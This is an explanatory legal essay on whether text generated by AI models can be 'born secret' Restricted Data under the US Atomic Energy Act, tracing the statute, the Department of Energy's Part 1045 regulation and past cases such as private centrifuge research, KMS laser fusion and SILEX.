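# Whether AI-generated text can be born-secret Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act

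## Nuclear secrets in US law and the question AI raises

Restricted Data is the US legal term for secret information about nuclear weapons, the plutonium and enriched uranium that go into them, and the use of those materials for energy. Congress created the category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which still governs it. Most US government secrets are secret because an official decided they should be, but lawyers and officials often describe Restricted Data as "born secret" or "born classified", meaning that information on these subjects is Restricted Data from the moment anyone creates it, whether in a weapons laboratory or at home. AI models raise a case that Congress could hardly have had in mind, because they can write technical text that no person has written before, and some of that text might describe how a nuclear weapon works.

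### Two systems of classification

The larger of the two US systems covers National Security Information and rests on the president's authority. Its current rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets four conditions that must all be met before information is classified. An official with written authority to classify must make the decision. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or come from work done by or for it. Its subject must be on a list that includes military plans and weapons of mass destruction. The official must also expect that disclosure would damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information stays unclassified. Classification normally ends within 25 years, though key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction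 can stay secret for longer.

The requirement of government ownership or control limits how the executive order applies to AI. If a private company trains a model with its own money on text from the open web, the government neither owns nor controls the model's output, so no official could classify that output under the order, however alarming it was. The order could still cover output from a model run by an agency or by a contractor on its behalf. Any authority to treat purely private model output as secret from the start must come from another source.

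The obvious candidate is the Atomic Energy Act, to which the Obama administration expressly left the handling of Restricted Data. In *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of a longer work on security classification, Arvin Quist writes that Restricted Data is distinctive in two ways: information falls into the class without anyone acting to put it there, and the government does not have to own or control it. A private person can therefore originate Restricted Data. Quist's account is the traditional one, but it fits awkwardly with the current regulations, which leave a decision about new information to named officials.

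Both systems use the same three levels of secrecy. The level measures how much harm disclosure would do, while the category identifies the body of law that makes the information secret. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, Restricted Data is Top Secret if it is vital to national security and its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. It is Secret if the expected damage is serious. The executive order sets the same damage tests for these two levels but does not require Top Secret information to be "vital". The tests differ at Confidential, the lowest level, where the standard is an expectation of "damage" for National Security Information and of "undue risk to the common defense and security" for Restricted Data.

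A document's markings therefore carry both pieces of information. The Department of Defense's *The Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020* (2020) gives the abbreviations S//RD and TS//RD for Secret and Top Secret Restricted Data. The same pairing appears in the name of the "Secret/Restricted Data" cloud that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) announced with Amazon Web Services in June 2026. Confidential Restricted Data has the same legal status under the Act as other Restricted Data. As the Department of Defense explains, Restricted Data never loses its status automatically, and only the Department of Energy can declassify it.

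### What the definition covers

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Act, at 42 U.S.C. 2014(y), define Restricted Data in one sentence as "all data concerning" any of three subjects, with an exception.

The subject that matters most for AI is the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". The Act defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device. The missile or aircraft that carries it does not count if it is a separable part. "Design" includes drawings and specifications, the information in them, and research and development data pertinent to that information. "Research and development" in turn includes "theoretical analysis", so a page of physics about how a bomb would behave can be design data even if nobody has drawn a blueprint or made any parts.

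The next category is "the production of special nuclear material". The Act defines special nuclear material as plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and any other material the responsible agency adds. Ordinary uranium ore does not count. Producing special nuclear material means making it, refining it or separating it from other substances, so this category includes methods of enriching uranium.

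The remaining subject is "the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy". Read literally, this covers how every nuclear power station in the country works, and most of that information is not secret.

The definition would be absurd without its exception for "data declassified or removed from the Restricted Data category" under section 142 of the Act. That section (42 U.S.C. 2162) directs the responsible agency to determine from time to time which data it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and to declassify them. Decades of such decisions have declassified a great deal. The Department of Energy's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations lists areas that officials presume to be unclassified, including basic physics and chemistry, civilian power reactors (but not enrichment technology), and general descriptions of how nuclear materials are made.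 Officials presume that detailed designs and functional descriptions of nuclear explosives are Restricted Data, even for weapons long retired. These presumptions are only a starting point for arguing about whether a particular piece of information is Restricted Data.

Section 142 also lets officials remove data from the Restricted Data category without making them public. The Departments of Energy and Defense can jointly move information that mainly concerns military use, such as where weapons are deployed or how many there are, into a separate category called "Formerly Restricted Data." Despite its name, this information is still secret. Intelligence about other countries' nuclear programs can be moved in a similar way and is then called Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information.

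Congress set no conditions on who produced the data, from what sources, for whom, or for what purpose, and it did not define "data." Anyone arguing that AI output can be Restricted Data will start from these omissions. It is hard to judge how much they matter, though, because Congress had no reason in 1954 to mention machines that write.

### Why Congress wrote it so broadly

Nuclear secrecy in the United States began with scientists, before the government took any interest. Quist recounts that from early 1940, physicists led by Leo Szilard held back papers on uranium fission for fear that Nazi Germany would use them. One withheld paper reported that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which makes graphite an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that the chain reaction can continue. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and spent the war trying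 to obtain enough heavy water instead. The carbon measurement is a clear example of a single laboratory result that was worth keeping secret. The Army's Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, then put the whole subject under military secrecy.

After the war, Congress had to decide how much of the wartime secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, introduced in December 1945, tried to leave basic science free and restrict only the related technical information, but the drafters could not clearly separate the two. In early 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic work in the United States and Canada, and members of Congress already doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough. The version that became law on August 1, 1946 controlled practically everything and let a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, decide what it could safely release.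 Quist counts this Act and its successor as the only US statutes to set up a program for restricting the spread of information.

By 1954, American companies wanted to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower had offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with friendly countries. The new Act kept the structure of the 1946 Act, with modest edits to the definition. Congress added the word "design" and replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material". The change to the declassification test mattered more. Previously, the Commission could release data only if publication would not "adversely affect" the common defense and security, a severe standard because almost any disclosure might do some harm. Now it could release data that posed no "undue risk", which allowed it to weigh the harm against the benefits. Quist judges that the 1954 Act changed the substance of classification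 very little but eventually led to the release of much more information.

The Atomic Energy Commission no longer exists, although the statute still names it. In 1974 Congress split its functions between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a short-lived research agency, whose work passed to the new Department of Energy in 1977. The department now runs the classification system for Restricted Data, and in the preamble to its 2018 rule it describes its authority over that information as government-wide. Other agencies hold many nuclear secrets, but they cannot decide for themselves whether a new piece of information is Restricted Data.

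### What a language model produces

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the public web, by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. A user then supplies a prompt, such as a question, an instruction or a long document. The model uses its weights to compute a probability for each possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The resulting text is the output. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, but much of their output matches no existing document. For example, given the dimensions of a house and asked how much heat it loses in January, a model can combine those figures with textbook physics and write a calculation that appears nowhere in its training text. Companies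 that run models commonly store prompts and outputs in logs, so a passage can remain on a server for weeks without anyone having read it. The weights are also a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

The Code of Federal Regulations defines "information" as facts, data or knowledge, as distinct from the medium that holds them. It defines "matter" as that medium, including electronic data at rest or in transit. Restricted Data is a kind of information. An output on a screen and its copy in a log are both matter, and whether they are secret depends on the information in them. Model weights are harder to classify, because nobody can read facts directly from the file.

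### A question without a public answer

Suppose a company trains a model on public material, and a user asks it about nuclear weapons. The model writes a correct description of a weapon's design, in more detail than any of its sources. Nobody at the company has ever held a security clearance, and no official has seen the text. Is the text Restricted Data?

The Department of Defense warns its staff that the internet can hold classified information without markings, as well as unclassified facts that become classified when combined. A developer who collects only public web pages therefore cannot be sure that the collection is free of Restricted Data.

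In the best-known attempt at an answer, *AI "Born Secret"?*, Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue that a model whose output contains instructions for a nuclear bomb "may well be communicating restricted data", and that drawing on public sources would probably be no defense. They rely on *United States v. Progressive*, the 1979 case in which a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, though they acknowledge that the decision does not bind other courts. Their view is a natural reading of the statute's words. But their post omits the regulation under which only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy, in writing, may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. It also does not address how far such a power could survive a constitutional challenge. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has called the policy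 "constitutionally questionable" even as applied to human authors.

Zhang and Henderson make a stronger case when they ask the government for thresholds and written guidance. They point out that private conversations with officials may work for a few large AI companies, but smaller developers need a clear process. As of December 2026, no such thresholds or guidance appear to be public, and no court is known to have ruled on whether AI-generated text can be born-secret Restricted Data.

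The closest thing to an official statement is the Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy Secretary Chris Wright issued that December. It warns staff that AI tools may produce "controlled information" and tells them to handle any such spillage (the escape of controlled data onto systems that should not hold them) under existing procedures. The department therefore accepts that a model can generate something sensitive that its user did not put in. But the policy covers the department's own use of AI, and it excludes basic and applied research and AI that forms part of a national security system. It does not address private companies' models or whether any output is Restricted Data.

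The department may have an unpublished answer. Its officials classify documents using detailed guides, and the Code of Federal Regulations limits even unclassified guides to people with a need to know. A developer outside the government therefore has to work from the statute, the regulations and a few old cases. If the traditional doctrine is right, a company could acquire a nuclear secret in a log that its employees may not lawfully show one another. If the status depends on an official's decision, the same log is an ordinary business record until an official signs a determination.

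## Whether information becomes Restricted Data at creation or by decision

The Atomic Energy Act supports the "born secret" doctrine better than the Department of Energy's own regulation does. Under that doctrine, anything within the Act's definition is Restricted Data as soon as it exists, and officials can only recognize it or release it. The alternative reading is that new information becomes Restricted Data when an authorized official determines that it is. The difference matters a great deal to a private author who has no clearance and no reason to expect a ruling, but hardly at all inside a weapons laboratory, where staff must protect anything that might be Restricted Data while they wait for a ruling.

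### The statute and the automatic reading

The Act defines Restricted Data to include "all data" on certain subjects, and data leave the class only when officials declassify or remove them under section 142. Congress wrote no procedure for adding data to it. Section 142 directs the agency to determine which data "within the definition of Restricted Data" it can safely publish, which implies that data can meet the definition before any official has reviewed them.

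Quist concludes that the government has no power to determine that information is Restricted Data, only the power to declassify it. He adds in a footnote that officials do decide whether particular information fits the definition. This concedes little, because on the automatic reading an official who finds that a calculation is Restricted Data is only recognizing a status it already had, just as a tax inspector who finds that a payment was taxable does not make it taxable.

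Quist attributes this strict rule to the possibility that a new discovery in the field might matter so much to national security that it has to be controlled immediately. If someone found a cheap way to enrich uranium, controls that began only after an official had read the paper might come too late.

The term "born secret" was also once fairly literal, because the information usually originated inside a classified program. During the Manhattan Project and for many years afterwards, most American work on atomic energy took place in government facilities, and under the 1946 Act the government owned essentially all the fissionable material in the country. Private companies, by contrast, developed much of the technology behind conventional weapons and then tried to sell it to the government, so an official had to act to classify it. In 1946, few people had reason to consider carefully how the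 rule would apply to someone outside the government's program.

The doctrine suits the people who run the system. Quist quotes Donald Woodbridge, a former classification officer for a Department of Energy contractor, who said that the words "born classified" give the professional "unanswerable authority". If everything starts out secret, the important decisions are about what to release. In a passage that FAS quotes from his book *Restricted Data*, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes how releasing some information helped to uphold the importance of withholding the rest.

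Even so, the automatic reading has never fully matched practice. Quist's example is research on separating isotopes, which is how uranium is enriched. Under procedures dating from Federal Register notices of 1967 and 1972, researchers can work openly on any method other than gaseous diffusion or the gas centrifuge until it shows a "reasonable potential" for separating practical quantities of special nuclear material. Quist remarks that this information becomes classified at "adolescence" and not at birth. The Act's definition covers the production of special nuclear material and makes no exception for early-stage research. Either the government had in effect declassified such research in advance, or it did not treat the statute as classifying all information as soon as it is created.

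### The regulation and the decision reading

The department's regulation is Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its text appears as *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) in the eCFR, the Code's continuously updated online version. The department first issued Part 1045 at the end of 1997 and rewrote it in 2018. According to Quist, neither the department nor its predecessors had codified rules on classifying and declassifying Restricted Data before the 1997 regulation.

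One definition in Part 1045 leans towards the automatic reading. Under section 1045.30, new information that falls within the Act's definition "is presumed classified as RD" until the Director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification makes an "initial determination" about it. The department added the definition to identify "the process by which new information is determined to be RD", according to the preamble to *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the notice that put the rewritten rule into force. The presumption governs how people treat the information for the time being, but it does not settle the information's status, because the Director can still decide either way.

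Section 1045.70 then adds a test that is not in the Act's definition. Before the Director can classify new information, it must concern one of the Act's subjects, and its unauthorized release must "reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defense and security". Congress used "undue risk" as the test for removing data from the class, and the department also uses it for adding data. For example, under a literal reading of the Act, a new but harmless detail of a weapon's design is Restricted Data until an official declassifies it, but under the regulation the Director should never classify it. If there is "significant doubt" about the need for secrecy, the Director cannot classify the information, which is also the rule for National Security Information.

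The rest of the drafting supports both readings. Part 1045 defines classified information as information "determined to be" Restricted Data, which implies that someone has made that decision. But it also lists Restricted Data among the categories "classified by the AEA", meaning by the Act itself, and its definition of Restricted Data copies the statute's without mentioning any determination.

Quist, writing about the earlier version of the rule, thinks the department overstepped. An official can find that information falls outside the definition, but he doubts that the Act lets an official leave information unclassified merely because the need for secrecy is doubtful. His account of practice offers a way to reconcile the two texts. Officials first ask whether new information fits the definition and, if it does, whether they can declassify it immediately. A decision not to classify such information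 would then combine a finding that it fits the definition with a decision to declassify it.

Under Part 1045, the Director of the Office of Classification can find that a weapon detail poses no undue risk and leave it unclassified. But the power to declassify Restricted Data belongs to a different official, the Director of Environment, Health, Safety and Security, who has not acted in this case. The current regulation therefore makes more sense if the detail was never classified than if the finding declassified it.

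### How officials reach a determination

Suppose a physicist at a weapons laboratory writes up a new kind of calculation. An RD Derivative Classifier, someone trained to judge from official guides whether a document contains Restricted Data, must review it. If no guide or properly marked source document covers the calculation, the classifier cannot decide. The document then goes to the official who manages Restricted Data for that agency and, if that official knows of no guidance either, to the Director of the Office of Classification. The Director has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance covers the information, and must report the result of any initial determination within 90 days of receiving the document. In the meantime, everyone must protect the document as at least Secret Restricted Data. The minimum was Confidential until the 2018 rewrite, when the Department of Energy raised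 it, reasoning that most Restricted Data is Secret.

The Director first checks a list of prohibitions. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to spare anyone embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection. They also may not classify information that bears solely on the physical environment or on public or worker health and safety.

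Officials also presume that information in six areas is Restricted Data and that information in fourteen others is unclassified. Several areas on one list have counterparts on the other, as these examples from the eCFR's *What are the classification and declassification presumptions?* show.

| Subject | Presumed Restricted Data | Presumed unclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Detailed designs, specifications and functional descriptions of nuclear explosives | Generic effects of nuclear weapons |
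| Materials | Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, where principally useful only for weapon design and analysis | Properties of uranium and plutonium at standard temperature and pressure |
| Production | Details of critical steps or components | General descriptions and theory of operation |
| Reactors | Features of military reactors that civilian power reactors do not share or need | Civilian power reactors, apart from enrichment technology |
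| Yields | Yields of specific weapons, as operational information | Yield ranges of US nuclear tests |

The boundary between weapon design and basic science is probably the hardest to apply. A calculation of how a metal behaves at the pressures inside a nuclear explosion is theoretical physics, which is on the unclassified list, but officials will presume it is Restricted Data if its principal use is designing or analyzing weapons.

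The presumptions are hard to reconcile with the definition in section 1045.30. Civilian power reactors are on the unclassified list, but a new measurement from a civilian power station concerns the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy, so it appears to be new information that everyone must presume classified until the Director rules. The sensible solution is to treat the department's past declassification of a subject as covering new data within it. Part 1045 supports this, since it lets the Director decide whether new information in a declassified area "warrants classification", unless the information is already widespread in the open literature. (Quist notes that officials used to read the Act as forbidding them to reclassify anything they had declassified.) In declassified areas, at least, new information seems to be unclassified until someone decides otherwise.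 There is no such conflict for detailed designs of nuclear explosives, where both presumptions favor secrecy.

Finally, the Director weighs seven considerations. One is whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would make the system look foolish. Four concern harm: whether publication would help others counter US weapons, significantly help adversaries develop a nuclear capability, help terrorists, or damage foreign relations. The department added the terrorism criterion in 2018. The other two are benefits to the public (through discussion, education and economic growth) and to government programs (through lower costs or better public acceptance). Part 1045 assigns them no weights. A Director who classifies the information also sets its level, and the decision normally goes into a classified guide.

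An official who weighs economic growth against foreign relations is making a policy choice, which is hard to describe as recognizing a status the information already had. This weighing is the best evidence in Part 1045 that information becomes Restricted Data by decision.

### Private information before the Secretary signs

The decision moves up to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy when a private person generates the information outside any government contract. If an engineer with no government connection writes a detailed weapon design on Monday and the Secretary signs a determination on Friday, the question is whether the document was already Restricted Data on Wednesday.

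If classification is automatic, the information has been Restricted Data since Monday, and the Secretary's signature only confirms that. Some of the regulation's wording fits this reading. In its list of officials' duties, the eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data* requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to determine "whether" private information "is classified as RD", as if the answer already existed. Quist accepts the odd consequence that people could create Restricted Data that they have no right to possess because they lack a clearance or an official need to know it.

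On the decision reading, the document is an ordinary private paper until Friday. The main support for this reading is section 1045.90, under which the department "may classify" private information, but "only" in writing and through one of those two officials. The earlier version, which Quist quotes, was even clearer in requiring a personal, written determination by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary "in order for" private information to be classified. In its preamble, the department describes the 2018 change as rewording for clarity, so there is no sign that it meant to drop this requirement.

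A middle position is that the document has been *presumptively* classified since Monday under section 1045.30, but that presumption was probably not written with private information in mind. If it applied here, it would last until the Director of the Office of Classification made an initial determination, and the Director has no authority to decide about private information. Section 1045.90 deals specifically with private information, and lawyers ordinarily let a specific provision prevail over a general one.

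Part 1045 contains little about what happens next. It sets no deadline for the Secretary and does not make clear whether the Director's criteria apply, though the Director's office would presumably do the analysis. The 30-day and 90-day limits start when an agency makes a request, and a private author has no equivalent way to demand an answer. Anyone can send the Director a written question about classification policy, and the Director will try to reply within 60 days. Anyone can also propose that the department declassify something, but the proposal must describe the information. The rule requires secure transmission only from people who already have access to classified nuclear information, so, read literally, it allows an outsider to send a suspected nuclear secret by ordinary mail.

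Once the Secretary has signed, the department must announce the determination in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices. The announcement need not reveal any details, so a second engineer who had independently worked out the same design might read it without realizing that it concerned her own notes. The department first used this procedure in 2001, for a laser method of enriching uranium called SILEX.

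If private information becomes secret only when the Secretary signs, what becomes secret depends heavily on who the Secretary is. FAS draws a similar lesson from Hazel O'Leary, who as Secretary from 1993 to 1997 released a complete list of US nuclear tests and the government's stocks of weapons-grade plutonium. The FAS reviewer would rather pick an agency head committed to openness than reword a classification regulation.

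### Whether a regulation can narrow the Act

The engineer's document is probably unclassified on Wednesday under the regulation's text, but probably Restricted Data under the Act's. An agency cannot repeal part of a statute by regulation, so the reading that information becomes Restricted Data by decision needs some support in the Act itself.

The most obvious legal basis for Part 1045 is the power to declassify. The rule might work as a standing declassification of all private information that the Secretary has not yet reviewed. This reading is hard to reconcile with section 142, under which the agency releases data it has determined can be published without undue risk. Officials cannot make that determination about a document none of them has read. The old policy on isotope separation is easier to defend on this ground, because officials could at least describe the kind of research they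 were leaving open and judge the risk in advance.

A more modest defense is that Part 1045 governs who may act on the definition of Restricted Data without changing it. The Act directs the agency to control the dissemination of Restricted Data, and the department could reasonably decide that only its two most senior officials should assert that control over a private citizen's work. Such a rule would bar the department from treating a private document as classified without the Secretary's signature. The Supreme Court held in *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954) that the Attorney General could not violate his own regulations, and courts have since applied the principle to other agencies.

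Section 146(b) of the Act denies the department any power to restrict information beyond what the Act or another law grants. This gives a private author only limited help, because if Congress did classify private information automatically, the Act itself grants the power to restrict it. The provision would matter only if a court first found the Act unclear on whether Congress did so.

A court would have to determine for itself whether information becomes Restricted Data at creation or by decision, because the Supreme Court ended deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A judge could therefore adopt the automatic reading despite Part 1045, or reject it even if officials insisted that the information was "born classified". The department has required the Secretary's or Deputy Secretary's signature since 1998, and a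 judge might give that some weight as evidence of what the Act permits.

The most defensible position combines the two readings. The Act's definition probably covers the engineer's document on Monday, but the regulation probably stops the department from treating it as classified until Friday. That would protect the engineer from the department until then, but not necessarily from a prosecutor who relied on the Act alone.

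### Whom the regulation binds

All of this assumes that Part 1045 applies to private people. Read literally, it does, and it would cover even a novelist who correctly guesses Restricted Data. Under section 1045.10, the main parts of the rule apply to any person or agency that has access to Restricted Data, generates information with "the potential to be" Restricted Data, or generates matter that potentially contains it. "Person" includes individuals, companies, universities and foreign governments.

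Anyone who generates or possesses matter that may contain Restricted Data must have the department review it before releasing it to the public. An earlier version of the rule required people with access to submit information that they *believed* might be Restricted Data. The department removed the reference to belief in 2018 because it thought a holder's belief might be unreliable. Under the current wording, a person could breach the rule without suspecting that it applied.

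In the preamble to the 2018 rule, however, the department wrote that the rule "applies to Federal agencies and private entities who have access to RD", and that the number of such private entities is "very small". Its two examples were holders of permits for access to Restricted Data and private entities whose operations involve isotope separation. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to consider the burden of their rules on small businesses, and the department made this statement in certifying that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of them. If the rule binds every small company that might write something sensitive, the department left those companies out of its count.

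A preamble does not override the text of a rule, and this one does not settle the question. Whether a private author "has access" to Restricted Data depends on whether the author's own work is Restricted Data, which is the point in dispute. On the automatic reading, the engineer had access as soon as she finished writing. The estimate of a very small number is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the department was thinking of a few known companies rather than the general public. No one raised the point when the department proposed the rule, and the only relevant comment concerned the deadline for appeals under the Freedom of Information Act.

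The rest of Part 1045 is also written for organizations inside the classification system. It assigns duties to agency managers, requires training before anyone receives access, and sends documents to classifiers whom a private author has no obvious way to reach. Causing information to be misclassified can lead to civil or criminal penalties under other laws, but for other violations the regulation mentions only administrative sanctions, such as reprimand, suspension or termination. These have little effect on anyone who is not a government employee or contractor.

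So section 1045.10, as written, probably covers private authors, but it gives the department little means of enforcing the rule against them. The serious legal risk to a private author comes from the Act's prohibitions. Part 1045 matters to that author mainly because it limits what the department may do.

### The expiry date that never took effect

In 2026 the department tried to give Part 1045 an expiry date. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump had told several agencies to add "sunset" provisions to their energy regulations, so that each regulation would lapse unless officials renewed it. The Department of Energy (2026) responded with a direct final rule, a procedure for changes that agencies expect nobody to oppose. Most of the regulations it covered would have expired after one year. Part 1045 and six others would have lasted five years, until July 13, 2031, because they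 bear on the department's ability to protect its people, facilities, materials and information. The Secretary or a designee could have extended any of them repeatedly, for up to five years at a time.

According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the department withdrew the rule after people objected, on July 9, 2026, four days before it was due to take effect. Some objectors complained that regulations could lapse even if the department never held the comment periods it had promised. A companion proposal, the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), would make the same changes. It was still pending when the law firm wrote, and the department had set no date for a final decision.

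The department wrote that it had listed only regulations it could lawfully allow to expire, and the list included Part 1045. That suggests it regards the Secretary's signature as a safeguard it chose to provide rather than one the Act requires. If Part 1045 lapsed and nothing replaced it, the Act's definition would stay in force without the signature requirement, the "undue risk" test for new information, or the rule about significant doubt.

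## Private work that the government has classified

The Department of Energy has publicly used the Secretary's power to classify private information only once, in 2001, for the SILEX laser enrichment process. Decades earlier, the Atomic Energy Commission had claimed control over private research on gas centrifuges and laser fusion. Department officials remember one other case but have disclosed almost nothing about it. None of these cases is known to have reached a court. Where a public record exists, the technology's developers were companies that already dealt with the government, and they cooperated.

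### Private centrifuge research

Through the 1950s the Commission avoided the question of whether private work could be Restricted Data by letting companies see such data only under contracts or access agreements. These bound the companies to its security rules, so it already controlled whatever they discovered. The fullest account of what came next is a study by Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's retired chief historian, which Congress published in a House committee report in 1980. Hewlett found that government lawyers had noticed the question by 1947. That year the Attorney General advised the Commission that Congress had apparently meant to cover all atomic development, "whether under government sponsorship or otherwise", but he suggested amending the Act to remove any doubt. The Commission forwarded his letter to Congress, but Congress did not act on it.

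The gap began to matter in 1960, when several American companies wanted to develop the gas centrifuge to enrich uranium. The Commission feared that cheap centrifuges in small, easily hidden plants would help other countries build weapons. It could hardly refuse the companies outright, because private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent work and the US government wanted American firms to compete. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the German and Dutch programs were completely uncontrolled, and there was concern that American secrecy would be pointless if European centrifuge technology stayed unclassified.

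The Commission settled on a permit system. Its staff first proposed giving companies access to classified centrifuge data if they shared their results and followed the security rules. The staff noted that a company that did not want the data would escape the rules. The Commission therefore extended the regulation to centrifuge work "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired", effective April 1961. Hewlett reads this as implying that private centrifuge research would inevitably produce Restricted Data. Because the rule covered a whole field in advance, no official had to examine and classify a particular company's results.

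By 1964 the Commission's own contractors were so far ahead that its staff thought it wise to stop sharing data with private firms. According to Quist, the Commission asked four companies with permits to give up their centrifuge research in the mid-to-late 1960s, and all four did. Because these companies had accepted permits, their compliance is weak evidence of what the government could demand of someone who had never dealt with it.

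The staff drafted a separate regulation, Part 26, for people without permits. It would have required anyone who wanted to pass on "Private Restricted Data" to get the Commission's permission. According to Hewlett, the staff first made clear in the 1964 draft that it read the Act's definition as covering everyone's information, including that of people who had never worked on a government atomic project.

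Wayne Barrett, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, doubted that Congress had given the government control over private ideas. He accepted that the definition of Restricted Data, read alone, could include private work. But he expected Congress to have mentioned such a drastic step, and he could not find the power elsewhere in the Act. He read the section on controlling dissemination as a statement of policy that granted no authority. Another section required contractors and licensees to keep uncleared people away from Restricted Data, which implied that the Commission had no such authority over anyone else. The power to make rules protecting Restricted Data covered data that people "received" in connection with activities under the Act. Barrett thought the criminal provisions were aimed at treasonable conduct and conspiracies, so he doubted they supported a general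 system of permits.

Franklin Parks, the Commission's lawyer on the subject, conceded that these arguments had "substantial merit" but replied that Barrett had ignored the history, especially the public's fear in 1945 of losing "the secret of the bomb". Hewlett judges that Parks never strictly refuted Barrett. That seems right, because the public's fear explains why Congress wanted secrecy but does not establish whom Congress meant to bind. The Justice Department eventually agreed to a version of the rule that left out references to criminal penalties.

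The Commission published two drafts for comment in 1967. The New York City Bar Association objected that the definition's failure to exclude private data was "fragile support" for such a large limit on private rights. In January 1969 the commissioners were still unconvinced and sent the legal questions out for more study, and they never issued Part 26.

### Laser fusion at KMS

Later that year the Commission faced the kind of case its staff had designed Part 26 to handle. KMS Industries was a Michigan company run by Keeve Siegel, a physics professor turned entrepreneur. Keith Brueckner, a theoretical physicist who consulted for the company, believed he had found a way to generate power from nuclear fusion with lasers. According to Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), which reports a lecture by Alex Wellerstein, Brueckner told the government about the idea in October 1969,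 and officials ordered the two men to suspend work immediately because they thought it was too close to the secret design of the hydrogen bomb. When the men persisted, officials threatened Brueckner with jail.

In Wellerstein's *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008), Brueckner recalled learning how the hydrogen bomb worked while consulting for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1953. He also recalled that the Commission had sent him to a fusion conference in the Soviet Union in 1968 and then paid for an early study of laser fusion. Scienceline reports that the Commission showed no interest and the Department of Defense paid instead, but in both accounts the early money came from the government. Brueckner denied stealing the idea but accepted that his knowledge of the bomb had probably influenced his designs. Under the present regulation, information produced under a government contract does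 not count as privately generated, so some of the KMS work might fall outside that category.

Brueckner and Siegel took their case to the Commission and met its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, who let them continue. Brueckner said the delay lasted only a few months. The Commission secured its control through a no-cost contract, under which a company accepts the government's rules on information without being paid for the work. Two years earlier, its General Counsel had called requiring private people to sign such contracts "very unorthodox", because governments normally act by regulation and order. But without Part 26, the Commission needed the company's agreement to give its control a firm legal basis. Brueckner remembered the officials as strict but fair, though Wellerstein notes that letters from the time give a different impression.

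The agreement left KMS at a disadvantage against the government's own scientists. The government was in effect both the company's regulator and its competitor, and it decided when each side could publish. In 1972 officials allowed John Nuckolls, who had been working on laser fusion in secret at the Livermore weapons laboratory, to publish an outline of the method. KMS lost much of its commercial advantage as a result. The decision also upset Brueckner, because Nuckolls could now publish points that classification had kept out of Brueckner's own papers. A patent application that Brueckner filed in July 1970 did not succeed until October 1981.

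KMS could still announce some of its results. In May 1974 it reported signs of fusion in its experiments, according to Physics Today's *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974). Brueckner returned to his university that year, and in 1975 Siegel had a fatal stroke while asking a congressional committee for support. The subsidiary they had created, KMS Fusion, then worked for the government under contracts from 1976 and 1977. It met all the contracts' requirements, according to *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Much of the subject stayed secret until December 1993, when the Department of Energy decided to declassify parts of its own laser fusion program, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994).

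### SILEX and the "AVLIS-like" case

SILEX is the clearest case, because the government followed a published procedure and the invention came from a private foreign company, Silex Systems of Australia. USEC, an American enrichment company that had been a government corporation until 1998, acquired rights to the process. The American and Australian governments knew about the work well before anyone classified it. President Clinton wrote to Congress in 1999 about nuclear cooperation with Australia in connection with SILEX.

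On June 26, 2001, the department announced that the Secretary had determined "certain privately generated information" about the process to be Restricted Data. Officials said the technology could help make weapons material as well as reactor fuel. *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), an issue of Steven Aftergood's FAS newsletter *Secrecy News*, quotes an official who called the classification process "non-adversarial" and said the owners would not contest the decision.

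The owners had some reason to be relaxed about classification. The rule then in force, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data* (2013), required the public notice to be consistent with "the interests of the private party" as well as with national security. A company with a valuable new process does not want its details in the Federal Register, and a legal ban on disclosure also hinders competitors. Silex Systems kept developing its process after it was classified and later licensed it to General Electric. Arms control groups, including FAS, argued against adopting the process because of the risk that it would spread.

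Secrecy News later described SILEX as the only case in which the government had classified privately generated information, but then published a correction. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then director of the department's Office of Classification, told Secrecy News that he knew offhand of at least one other case, involving "an AVLIS-like technology". AVLIS, or atomic vapor laser isotope separation, is another laser method of enriching uranium. The correction does not give the maker, the deciding official, the date or the outcome. The case probably predates the 1998 rule, since the department should have announced any later determination and the SILEX notice was the first of its kind. If so, the Secretary need not have been involved.

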